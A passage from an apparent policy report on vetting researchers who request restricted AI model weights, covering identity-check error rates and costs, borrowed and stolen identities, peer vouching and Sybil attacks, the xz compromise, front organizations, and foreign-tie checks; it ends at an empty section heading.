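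Fatima and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration, which recruited 3,991 people across the country to photograph their own IDs and faces with their own phones. All of the participants were genuine, so every rejection was an error. Four of the five products tested rejected between 10.5% and 15.8%, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average rate of 15.8%. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. Two others showed no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone, so a host can reduce unequal treatment by choosing its vendor carefully. The study does not name the vendors, so the host would have to ask each one for independent test results broken down by demographic group.

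Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't retake a bad photo as Anthropic's users can. Final rejection rates are probably lower when people can try again, but a second attempt may not help someone with a poor camera or a worn ID card.

The study did not measure how many impostors would get through, but the US Department of Homeland Security tested this in 2025, examining each step of the check separately. Document checks did worst, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent IDs. One rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. A vendor's low rejection rate may just mean that it accepts almost everyone.

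One company did much better. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports that its system accepted 0.88% of fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. Microblink says no other vendor stayed under the 10% limit on every measure.

Face comparison was more reliable. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the ID's owner. Even so, the vendor Shufti reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%.

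Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active liveness detection systems caught enough of the attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did. That passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

If a host could combine the best reported system for each step, it would wrongly reject just under 4% of honest applicants, assuming errors at different steps were independent. The best complete product in Fatima and colleagues' study wrongly rejected 10.5%. Newer software may explain some of the difference, but people at home also have worse lighting and older phones than a test facility. A host should therefore give more weight to tests under ordinary conditions.

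Error rates for foreign documents are harder to find. The genuine IDs in the 2025 document test came from Maryland and California. Biometric Update reports that accuracy in an earlier Homeland Security test depended on which state had issued the ID and which phone took the picture. If accuracy varies between American states, a host should not assume that software will read a Ghanaian identity card as well as a California license.

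Veriff's *Plans & Pricing* advertises support for documents from more than 230 countries and territories and decisions that are about 99.6% accurate, but a single average can hide poor results for countries with few users. Database lookups can also favor Americans. For example, the ID number lookup that Stripe advertises covers only US Social Security numbers.

### What a check costs

List prices for commercial identity checks are low. Didit charges $0.33 for a full check, including $0.15 for the document, $0.10 for liveness and $0.05 for the face comparison. Veriff's cheapest plan costs $0.80 per check, and for $1.39 its staff also review cases that the software can't decide. Stripe charges $1.50 for a document and selfie check. Persona's small-business plan costs $250 a month and includes 500 checks or reports.

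At these rates, a host that checked 1,000 people spread evenly over a year would pay:

| Vendor and plan | Cost for 1,000 checks | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Didit | $330 | |
| Veriff Essential | $800 | Automated decisions only |
| Veriff Plus | $1,390 | Staff review unclear cases |
| Stripe | $1,425 | First 50 checks free |
| Veriff Premium | $2,508 | Monthly minimum of $209 applies |
| Persona Essential | $3,000 | Annual contract |

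These figures leave out optional extras. Screening each person against sanctions and other watchlists, for example, adds $0.64 per check at Veriff.

Handling honest people who fail the checks may cost more than the checks themselves. If the vendor wrongly rejected 105 of the 1,000, in line with the best product in Fatima and colleagues' study, and the host's staff spent 15 minutes on each at $60 an hour, the host would pay $1,575, more than Stripe charges to check all 1,000.

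### Forged and stolen identities

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on document fraud, cites cases in which AI-generated documents passed automated checks. It also mentions a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), however, finds that underground sellers seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing.

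The two accounts are compatible, since a forger does not need AI to fool a weak document check. Whether the vendor relies on a picture matters more to the host. Image software can improve the look of a fake passport page, but it can't produce the issuing government's digital signature. Validating the certificate is therefore a better defense than trying to spot each new kind of fake image.

Generative tools can also alter a face or replace the portrait on a document, which could let an impostor pass the selfie step. NIST's rules for video sessions include controls against manipulated video. A host should ask whether its vendor has tested for this, as well as for printed photos and masks.

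A stolen identity is harder to detect in a database because the person exists and the details are correct. North Koreans have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs, and North Korea uses the wages to evade sanctions and fund its weapons programs. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes conspirators who used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income* describes another defendant, who sold stolen identities to workers who used them to get jobs at 40 companies. He was sentenced to 60 months.

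Laptop farms were still operating in September 2026, when federal agents targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate for commercial checks, because the employers vetted people in different ways and prosecutors count only the schemes they discover.

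### When the real person takes part

Some of the people in these cases lent their identities willingly. In March 2023, a Maryland man showed his own driver's license and US passport in a video interview with the head of a Virginia technology company. The company hired him as a software developer and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Someone in Shenyang, China, then did the work using his login.

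The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* says the worker was probably North Korean. The résumé listed a degree and 16 years of experience, but the Maryland man had neither. He got jobs this way at at least 13 companies, which paid over $970,000 in total. His co-conspirators gained access to sensitive government systems. In December 2025 he was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

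More identity checks would not necessarily have helped. The FAA authorized the man to receive a Personal Identity Verification card, which NIST counts as superior evidence. He could legitimately present his own documents, and the deception was about who would do the job.

Fortune reports that the company took two screenshots of "him" holding up the documents, and that the authorities believe the screenshots show two different people. Comparing the faces might have exposed the switch, but it would not catch someone who lends his identity and attends every call himself.

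Three other Americans lent their identities to overseas workers and helped them pass employers' video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. One, a soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two earned at least $3,450 and $4,500, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The smallest sum is close to the price of five first-author places from a paper mill, so a determined buyer could afford both a borrowed identity and a publication record.

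A host is less likely than an employer to notice a borrowed identity. Employers see months of work and pay wages that investigators can trace. The host may see only one application and one download, and the person who lent the identity can pass on the file without ever using it.

A second selfie at the time of download would show whether the person who passed the check is present. It wouldn't stop someone who willingly lends their identity, because they could take the second selfie too. A call to the applicant about the research, or a question to one of their colleagues, is more likely to expose someone recruited only for their passport.

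### What a proven name is good for

Even a perfect identity check would prove only that the document is genuine and that the person in front of the camera matches it. The host could then compare the name and birth date with exclusion lists. It could also recognize someone it had banned who applied again from a new account. Veriff, for example, lets customers block up to 1,000 faces from passing again.

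A verified name also gives investigators a lead after a leak. But if the real recipient is in a country that won't cooperate, the name may lead only to the person who lent it, who may be punished instead of the recipient. US courts sentenced the Americans who lent their identities, while the Justice Department's account calls the worker in Shenyang "John Doe".

The check does not test competence or purpose. The Cleveland State professor who misused NIH's genetic data would have passed, and so would someone with a valid passport and no research training. A host that shows "identity verified" next to an application should make sure its reviewers don't read this as approval of the project.

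### Keeping identity documents private

To apply, honest researchers have to give a company pictures of their passports and faces. If someone steals those pictures, the researchers can replace their passports but not their faces.

In September 2026, the identity verification firm IDScan confirmed that hackers had obtained customer information from its cloud platform. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a criminal marketplace was offering access to about 153 million driver's license scans from the United States and Canada. IDScan posted a notice on its website but instructed search engines not to list the page. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a later filing put the number of people affected at 13 million. The marketplace had an interest in exaggerating, and some people's licenses may have been scanned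 more than once.

Anthropic leaves the images with Persona and can view them there when necessary, such as to review an appeal. This avoids a second copy, though applicants still depend on Persona's security. Anthropic sets the retention limits and does not use the data to train its models. Persona may use the data to provide the service and improve its fraud prevention.

Retention periods vary. Veriff keeps data available to customers for three months on its cheapest plan and six months on the others. Customers can add two years for an extra 30 cents per check. Veriff also reserves the right to keep personal data for its own purposes where the law allows. Vendors can delete data sooner if a customer insists. The vendors in Fatima and colleagues' study had to erase all data within 24 hours of each transaction.

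A host has reason to keep some information longer, because a leak may surface years after the download. It could keep the person's name, birth date, type of document, and the date and result of the check, and have the vendor delete the images once any appeal is over. Investigators would still have a name, and anyone who broke into the host's records would find no passport scans.

*Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (Arlazarov, 2026) argues for designs in which outside firms receive and store less sensitive data. Digital identity documents could help. Under one of NIST's IAL2 options, people unlock a digital document on their own device and present details that the issuer has signed. The host or vendor can verify the signature without collecting a photo of a card. Anthropic does not currently accept mobile driver's licenses, so its users cannot use this option.

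A researcher's name can also be verified without being published. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for researchers who check published claims. The administrator would know who each contributor was, but contributors could appear in public under a stable pseudonym. They could also choose delayed disclosure or identity escrow, in which a trusted party holds the name and reveals it only under agreed conditions.

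Full escrow would be awkward for restricted weights because the host would never learn the applicant's name. It couldn't check the name against the applicant's papers or call their department, and would have to trust the escrow holder to do so. Public pseudonyms are more practical. The host could know who has the weights but publish only the institution, the project and a pseudonym, so thieves couldn't learn from the public list whom to target.

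## Can researchers vouch for one another?

An applicant's colleagues often know things that passports and publication lists don't show, such as who did the experiments and who leaves a laptop unlocked. In peer vouching, someone the host already trusts draws on this knowledge to state that a newcomer deserves trust too. The person vouching commits only themselves, unlike a university official who sponsors an applicant.

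Vouching takes little effort, and it can work for researchers without an institution if they know someone who already has access. But each person admitted may later vouch for others, so one mistaken admission can lead to more.

### arXiv's endorsement rule

The preprint server arXiv, which holds about three million papers, has long required authors to get an endorsement before they post their first paper in a field. Until recently, most got one automatically because they had an email address at a known university or laboratory, and only the rest had to find an established author to endorse them.

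arXiv ended this in mathematics in December 2025. According to its page *Math Endorsement*, an automatic endorsement now takes both an institutional address and a claimed paper, meaning one that a co-author posted and the newcomer has registered as their own work too. The co-author is in effect the voucher. Newcomers without such a paper have to ask someone for an endorsement. On January 21, 2026, arXiv stopped accepting an email address alone in every other field as well.

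Jones (2026) reports in *Science* that arXiv made the change to stem a rising number of fraudulent submissions, many of them written with AI. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told her the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Having to find an endorser may well deter such people, but it probably won't deter someone who wants restricted weights badly enough to buy a false identity.

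To get a personal endorsement, the newcomer sends an established author a six-character code, which the author enters on arXiv's website. Endorsers must have posted enough papers in the field between three months and five years earlier. The minimum in computer science is three papers, according to *Public ML Community Post*. In that post, a newcomer asked strangers on a Hugging Face forum for an endorsement and included the code for anyone to use. arXiv recommends asking someone the newcomer knows, such as a thesis advisor.

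arXiv tells endorsers that they should either know the person or see the paper. They don't have to read it closely or check that it is correct, only that it suits the subject and that the author knows the basic facts of the field. This is a sensible standard for a preprint server, where moderators still look at each paper and can withdraw a bad one. But an endorser who confirms that a paper is about machine learning has given no opinion on whether its author would keep a dangerous file secure. A host that accepted arXiv endorsements as credentials would be relying on a promise nobody had made.

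Some endorsers check more than arXiv requires. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus writes in *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* that he receives many requests and that generative AI has increased the number. He requires a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge and a complete draft of the paper, which he skims and then runs through an automated AI review. A host of model weights could do all of this itself, so vouching adds something only when the voucher knows the applicant.

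### Submissions since the change

The new rule has not reduced the total number of papers. Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the 20,569 it received two years earlier. Those submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On October 1, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

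These totals are weak evidence of whether endorsement works, because they combine newcomers with authors who already had an endorsement. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author, which a check on first-time authors cannot prevent. The totals also don't show how many newcomers gave up or how many endorsers refused.

arXiv relies heavily on being able to act after it admits someone. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that new authors get a closer look, while an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern. arXiv can also revoke a mistaken endorsement before the author's next paper. A host that has already sent out its model weights has no similar chance to correct a mistake.

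### Why vouching alone cannot keep out false identities

In a Sybil attack, one actor creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the attack in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, which considers how participants in a computer network who know one another only through messages can tell whether two identities belong to different participants.

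One way to limit false identities is to require participants to use a scarce resource, such as computing power. Suppose each must solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 participants, but no more. Everyone must take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same computers to pass as any number of participants.

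Vouching does not keep out false identities. Douceur proves that if a system accepts anyone whom *q* participants vouch for, then *q* dishonest participants can bring in as many false identities as they like. If the rule requires two participants to vouch, two dishonest ones are enough. He concludes that an open system can rule out false identities only if a central authority certifies identities, or under unrealistic conditions in which all participants have similar resources and the system can test them all at the same time.

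A host is a central authority, so it can require identity proofing before anyone vouches or is vouched for. To add a false member, an attacker then needs a stolen, forged or borrowed identity instead of just a free email account. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, since some people willingly lend their identities.

Having many false identities can help a thief get the weights, even though the thief needs only one copy. If the host requires two members to vouch for each applicant, an attacker who already controls two members can supply both endorsements.

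### Limiting what each link lets in

Two computer science papers propose counting links between people rather than counting identities. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky, Gibbons and Flaxman, 2006) and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons, Kaminsky and Xiao, 2008) treat a community as a network in which a link joins two people who trust each other. An attacker can easily invent a million identities and link them all to one another, but has to deceive an honest person to link any of them to that person. The papers call such a link an attack edge.

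Both methods use random routes, which move from member to member along the links. In SybilGuard, an honest member accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. Routes from two honest members almost always cross if they are long enough. A route that starts among the false identities can reach the honest part of the network only through an attack edge. Each member decides in advance, at random, which outgoing link follows each incoming one, so all routes that arrive through the same attack edge continue along the same path. The false identities therefore have to share a few paths, no matter how many the attacker invents, and this limits how many can get in.

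For a network of *n* honest members, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √*n* log *n* false identities per attack edge. SybilLimit uses many short routes instead of a few long ones and reduces this to the order of log *n*. In simulations with a million members, SybilGuard accepted roughly 2,000 false identities per attack edge and SybilLimit accepted about 10.

These guarantees depend on three assumptions:

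- The member doing the checking is honest.
- There are few attack edges. For SybilLimit, their number must stay well below *n* / log *n*.
- The honest network is well connected, so that a short random route from any member could end almost anywhere in it.

The last assumption is doubtful for researchers. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured real social networks and found them less well connected, in this sense, than the designers had assumed. Networks based on real acquaintance, such as co-authorship, were the least well connected. Researchers cluster by laboratory and specialty, and an honest laboratory with few outside collaborators can look much like a cluster of invented people.

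Attack edges may not be rare either. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren in 2011 and found that most were linked to real users and not to one another. People accept contact requests from strangers. A host should therefore count only links that take effort to form, such as a year of working together, and ignore LinkedIn connections.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound is better suited to voting than to sharing restricted weights. With 1,000 attack edges and 10 false identities for each, an attacker would control 10,000 identities in a network of a million, or about 1%. That would hardly affect a vote, but it could let up to 10,000 people leak the weights. A host can still apply the general idea without either algorithm by limiting how many people any one member brings in.

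### How one bad admission spreads

Suppose each member may vouch for three newcomers, and a newcomer needs only one member's support. A single dishonest member can admit three accomplices, who admit nine more, who admit another 27. That makes 39 accomplices after three rounds and 363 after five. In general, if each member may vouch for *k* people, one bad admission can lead to *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ʳ more after *r* rounds.

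The host can slow this down in several ways. The table assumes that dishonest members use every vouch they have and that no honest member helps them.

| Rule | Dishonest members at the start | Further bad admissions after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One voucher, three vouches each | 1 | 39 |
| The same, but each member may vouch only once a year and newcomers wait a year | 1 | 7, over three annual rounds |
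| Two vouchers, three vouches each | 1 | 0 |
| Two vouchers, three vouches each | 2 | 13 |
| Two unrelated vouchers, three vouches each | 2 | 3 |

Requiring two members to vouch for each applicant stops a lone dishonest member from admitting accomplices, but two dishonest members can pool their vouches. With three vouches each, they can admit three accomplices. Those three have nine vouches, enough to admit four more, and the number admitted grows by about half each round.

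The host can stop accomplices from admitting more accomplices by requiring that an applicant's two vouchers have never vouched for each other and were not vouched for by the same person. Accomplices admitted by the same two dishonest members then can't admit anyone together. Four dishonest members could still get around this by working in separate pairs, since an accomplice of one pair could vouch alongside an accomplice of the other. The host should also rule out pairs of vouchers who work in the same laboratory or often publish together, since they may both be relying on the same impression of the applicant.

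A dishonest member may also trick an honest one into giving the second vouch. If this works one time in ten, each dishonest member who makes three attempts gets an average of 0.3 accomplices admitted, and the expected total over three rounds is about 0.4 instead of 39. If it works more than one time in three, each dishonest member gets more than one accomplice admitted on average, and the group can keep growing. The benefit of a second voucher therefore depends mainly on how often honest members vouch for people they barely know.

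A waiting period gives the host time to discover a bad admission before that person can vouch for others. If newcomers can't vouch for anyone in their first year and the host discovers a bad admission within the first few months, it has to review only three people. It needs to record who vouched for whom so that it can find them. The wait shouldn't delay honest researchers' own work, because they can use the weights in the meantime.

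On arXiv, with a limit of two papers a month, a newcomer could post three papers across the end of one month and the start of the next, and meet the three-paper minimum only about three months later. Moderators would have to accept the papers, but a language model can now write plausible ones.

These limits on vouching keep one bad admission from leading to others, but they don't protect against the first. A dishonest member who already has the weights can leak them without recruiting anyone, so the host still needs other checks before admitting people.

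### Bribes and favors

Buying a vouch is simpler than inventing a network of people. A researcher who lets a paper mill add strangers as co-authors might also vouch for them. arXiv's mathematics rule makes bought authorship more useful, since a paper posted there by a co-author counts toward automatic endorsement.

Favors may be more common than bribes and are harder to spot. Researchers could trade vouches, as some AI conference reviewers traded favorable reviews. A host can look for pairs of members who vouched for each other's students, or for a member who vouched only for newcomers from the same place. Either pattern is a reason to ask questions, but it may be innocent, since laboratories that work together closely will naturally recommend each other's people.

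Many people who vouch for someone as a favor have no bad intent. A professor may find it awkward to refuse a colleague's request and may assume that the host will do the real checking, while the host assumes the professor did it. Specific questions help because "How long have you worked with this person, and on what?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Do you recommend this person?", and a false answer is easier to prove later.

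### Patient trust-building and the xz compromise

An attacker can also earn trust by doing useful work for a while. The best-known case is xz, a free compression tool installed on most Linux systems. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually gained authority to change the code and publish new versions.

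In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let anyone with the matching secret key run commands on many affected machines through SSH, the standard tool for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then the code had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers use.

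The attackers were patient, and they probably also ran a Sybil attack, since the accounts that pressed Collin look like their inventions. Collin had good evidence for his decision because he had seen many months of competent work, more than most vouchers have seen from an applicant. Neither a one-year waiting period nor a rule that vouchers must have worked with the person would have helped.

An identity check might have stopped Jia Tan, who appeared only in text. It is not publicly known who used the name. If a host required a passport check and a video call as well as a vouch, such an attacker would need a willing person or a stolen identity, and would have to keep up the pretense face to face.

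Freund could find the xz backdoor because it ran on his own machine, but a recipient who quietly copies restricted weights leaves nothing for others to notice. An attacker who starts building trust after a model's release may not gain it until freely downloadable models have caught up. Attackers who already have a reputation when the host announces the model are more dangerous. A host should put little trust in relationships that began after the announcement, but older ones can be false too, as Jia Tan's was.

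### Making vouchers answerable

Someone who vouches for a newcomer has little reason to be careful if they lose nothing when the newcomer turns out to be a thief. Endorsers on arXiv risk little. The site can suspend their ability to endorse, but its one-year ban for unchecked AI writing applies to a paper's authors, not their endorsers.

The penalty needed to deter a bribe depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an attacker offers $2,000 for a vouch and the voucher expects a 5% chance that a leak will be traced back to them. The penalty would have to feel like a loss of more than $40,000, since 5% of $40,000 is $2,000. If the host marks each copy of the weights and the chance rises to 50%, a loss of just over $4,000 is enough. In Times Higher Education, Reese Richardson makes a related point about arXiv's ban, which is that authors who are caught have little incentive to stop if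 they are rarely punished. Tracing copies may therefore deter bribes more than harsher punishment would.

Some evidence suggests that people choose better when they have a stake in the outcome. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012), Beaman and Magruder hired people in Kolkata for short tasks and let them refer a friend or relative for the next round. Some received a fixed fee for the referral, while others earned more if the person did well. When pay depended on results, people referred fewer relatives, and the most able participants brought in better workers. However, participants faced no punishment for a bad referral.

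The main objection is that honest people will stop vouching. They gain nothing when a colleague gets the weights, so even a small risk of punishment may make them refuse. If they know the colleague well, the expected cost is tiny: with a $40,000 penalty, a 5% chance that a leak is traced and a one in 1,000 chance that the colleague leaks the file, it is $2. For a stranger with a one in 50 chance of leaking it, the expected cost is $40. But few people would calculate it this way, and many would refuse for fear of losing their own access over someone else's mistake. Those who still vouched would do so mostly for close colleagues. This is safer for the host, but it worsens a problem that an independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) already objects to in arXiv's system, the exclusion of outsiders.

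Group lending partly tests whether vouching works, because some banks make each borrower in a small group liable for the others' debts. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomized trials with a bank in the Philippines. When the bank removed joint liability from existing groups, defaults did not increase, and after three years those groups were larger than the ones that had kept it. In areas where the bank was just starting, defaults were also no higher without joint liability, but fewer groups formed. Joint liability thus seems to have discouraged some people from joining without improving repayment. The borrowers still met every week and mostly knew one another, so the result may not apply to researchers who vouch for someone on another continent.

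A milder penalty would avoid much of the objection. After a leak, the host could suspend the voucher's right to vouch but leave their own access alone unless they had lied. A supervisor who truthfully wrote "I have worked with her for two years" would face at most a few questions and a pause in vouching. Someone who wrote the same about a person they had never met would lose access, and the host could tell their institution.

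Hosts could also copy arXiv, which lets an endorser record that they do not wish to endorse someone and does not tell the requester. A professor could then report doubts about a former student without starting a quarrel. The host should ask for a reason and check it, because a rival could use a private refusal to block a competitor's work.

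## How can a host detect front organizations and hidden foreign ties?

A colleague can vouch for someone without knowing who else pays them, and a university can sign for an employee whose second job it has never heard of. A host that worries about a state or company obtaining weights through an intermediary has three separate problems:

- An invented institution exists only as a website and some paperwork.
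- A real institution has staff and does research but hides who controls it.
- A real researcher at a genuine university hides a second post or funder.

Front organizations include invented institutions and institutions with a hidden controller. A researcher who hides a second post is harder to spot, because the employer named on the form is real and may know no more about the other post than the host does.

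### Invented institutions

In June 2026 the Justice Department said that federal authorities had seized the web addresses of 13 fake organizations created by suspected Chinese agents. Most posed as consulting firms, and two called themselves peace foundations. From November 2023, the people behind them advertised analyst jobs to Americans with access to government secrets and paid for inside information. They used stolen identities, AI-generated photographs, contracts and confidentiality agreements. They deny that any foreign government was involved.

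These organizations were looking for people with secrets, but the same materials would make a plausible application for weights. The NTI framework suggests looking at an unfamiliar institution's website, but all 13 of them had one. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) reports that investigators learned of the sites from people who had dealt with them and noticed something odd, such as payment in cryptocurrency. A host is unlikely to get such tips, because a front that wants weights may never approach anyone else.

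The host therefore needs records that other people keep. Each has its own warning signs, and most of the signs have innocent explanations:

| Record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Company or charity register | The institution says it dates from 2009 but registered last year | It changed its legal form |
| Published accounts | It claims 40 staff but reports almost no spending | A parent university pays the salaries |
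| Domain registration and archived web pages | The web address is a few months old or used to belong to someone else | It changed its name |
| Grant databases | No funder lists a grant to it | It relies on donations, or its country has no public database |
| Publications | Only the applicant has published from it | It is new or very small |

A clean entry in a company register proves little, since in many countries anyone can set up a company online within days. Older records that agree with one another are much harder to fake. If several signs are suspicious, the host can ask the institution to name a funder or research partner, then contact that organization using details the host finds independently.

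### Institutions that hide who controls them

An institution with real laboratories and ten years of papers would pass all these checks, even if it existed to obtain technology for someone else. Feldman and colleagues concede that institutional vetting is not a complete defense against well-funded states, which can set up their own institutions. They suggest learning from banks, which have ways to detect customers who hide behind complicated ownership.

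Banks try to identify an organization's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Suppose a defense company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a research institute. The defense company has only a 36% financial share of the institute, but it controls the holding company and therefore the institute. A reviewer who multiplied the percentages and looked for a majority would miss that control.

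Public records of company ownership vary by country. British companies must publicly name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, while the United States has no public register of company owners. Where no register exists, the host can ask for an ownership chart and supporting documents. If the applicant refuses to provide them, the host can reasonably offer hosted access instead of the weights.

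Many research institutes have no owner, but a funder may still choose the director or have first claim on the results. Annual reports, grant databases and the acknowledgments in the institute's papers can show who funds the institute. The host could also ask who else has a right to the project's results and put the answer in the contract.

### What it means to be on a list

Once the host knows an applicant's employers, owners and funders, it can check them against published lists. Checking only the institution named on the form would miss most fronts, because a front may have been created to hide a listed organization's involvement.

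The lists serve different purposes. The Canadian government denies research grants to a project that would advance a sensitive technology if anyone working on it has a post at, or support from, an organization on its list. The list had 85 Chinese, 12 Iranian and six Russian institutions at its launch, according to True North. The US military has a similar list, named after Section 1286 of a 2018 defense law. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, publishes a tracker of more than 180 Chinese entities, with information on their defense contracts, industry partners and military ties.

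| List | What inclusion means | What a host can conclude about a requester who works there |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Exporters need a license to send the organization items covered by US export rules | Get legal advice before sending anything |
| US Section 1286 list | The Pentagon considers the institution a risk to research it funds | Ask about the person's department, funding and military work |
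| Canada's named research organizations | The institution has ties to military, defense or state security bodies that could threaten Canada | Ask the same questions |
| ASPI tracker | ASPI has profiled the entity and rated its risk from low to very high | Nothing until the reviewer reads the rating and the reasons for it |

None of these lists describes an individual's conduct. OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON* notes that Canada's list bars no one from anything outside the grant policy, so a host that treated it as a general blacklist would be using it for a purpose Canada did not give it.

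Canada's policy warns that research with organizations that aren't on its list can still be risky. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, for example, was on a US list but not on Canada's. According to a Government of Canada briefing note (2024), the US listing came from a separate issue, and Canada's public health agency would already regulate collaboration with the institute's high-security laboratories.

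The Section 1286 list is also becoming less useful for singling people out, because it now includes employers so large that a host can infer little from a match about what any one scientist does. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, three prominent civilian universities, bringing the total to 130 institutions, according to Kharon. The Pentagon can no longer fund basic research that involves any of them. The University of Illinois told its researchers that the Pentagon had also added the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of more than 100 institutes.

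### Deciding what counts as a tie

A host could borrow much of Canada's precise definition of a tie. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that only current posts and support count. Publishing with someone at a named organization does not make a researcher affiliated with it. This matters in fields where one paper from a large consortium may have hundreds or thousands of co-authors, many of whom have never met.

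Canada can fairly ignore past ties when it awards a grant, because it can stop the grant if the researcher later takes a forbidden post. Applying the same rule to model weights would leave a gap, because someone could resign the week before applying to download them and return the week after. A host could reasonably ask about ties from the past year or two, and follow up on any old tie rather than refuse the request because of it.

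Canada advises researchers who leave a named organization to keep their resignation letter or emails from former colleagues, because the organization's website may continue to list them. A foreign staff page that lists an applicant may therefore be out of date.

### Researchers with a second post

NIH has spent eight years pursuing scientists who did not disclose foreign jobs or funding. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations against 721 scientists since 2017. By June 12, 2026, NIH had contacted the institutions of 273 of them. China was the country of concern in 243 of these cases.

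NIH staff found 135 of the 273 cases themselves, mostly by noticing that grant documents did not match published material. Another 85 came from self-disclosure and 53 from the FBI. The outcomes so far, with 26 reviews still open, are:

| Finding or outcome | Cases | Share of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed award from a talent program, which recruits scientists from abroad | 140 | 51% |
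| No violation | 10 | 4% |
| Scientist resigned or lost their job | 122 | 45% |
| Institution took the scientist off NIH grants without ending their employment | 57 | 21% |

Only three scientists were convicted of crimes. The government received or was promised $39.6 million in repayments across 55 cases, mostly without going to court. These figures are good evidence that scientists sometimes conceal major commitments from their employers. But an undisclosed grant is a serious violation under NIH's rules even if nothing confidential changed hands, so the figures are not a count of spies.

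*Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) describes typical cases with identifying details removed. In one, a scientist worked full-time at an American medical school, had a second full-time contract at a foreign university, and had thanked foreign funders in several papers. When NIH asked about the grants, the school replied that he denied receiving foreign money, and it found the grant applications only after NIH pressed further. A host that asks a university about a researcher's foreign ties may likewise hear only what the researcher told the university.

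Papers that reveal an undeclared foreign grant can also suggest that the researcher did not mean to hide it. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* quotes a critic who says many scientists did not realize they had to report grants from outside their American university. The critic says the grants were almost always visible elsewhere in the same application, for example in the papers listed there.

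A host can often distinguish a misunderstanding from a lie by asking a precise question. The host can ask applicants to list every post, paid or unpaid, and every source of research money in the past three years, including those outside their main job. A general question about conflicts of interest is more likely to get a careless no. A reviewer can then compare the list with the affiliations and acknowledgments in the applicant's recent papers and ask about anything missing. Someone who forgot an honorary post will usually explain it, whereas the scientist in Lauer's example offered a new story after the school found the grant applications.

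Reviewers need to be sure they have the right person. Many names that differ in Chinese characters look identical in the Latin alphabet, so a search for "Wei Zhang" mixes the careers of many people. Matching the ORCID iD or email address avoids most of these errors. Without that step, the search will produce more false suspicions about Chinese researchers than about others, even if the reviewer is unbiased.

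Public records show only ties that someone wrote down, so a host can't use them to find a private payment or a promise to a relative. Only a government investigator could ask the applicant's contacts about these.

### The China Initiative

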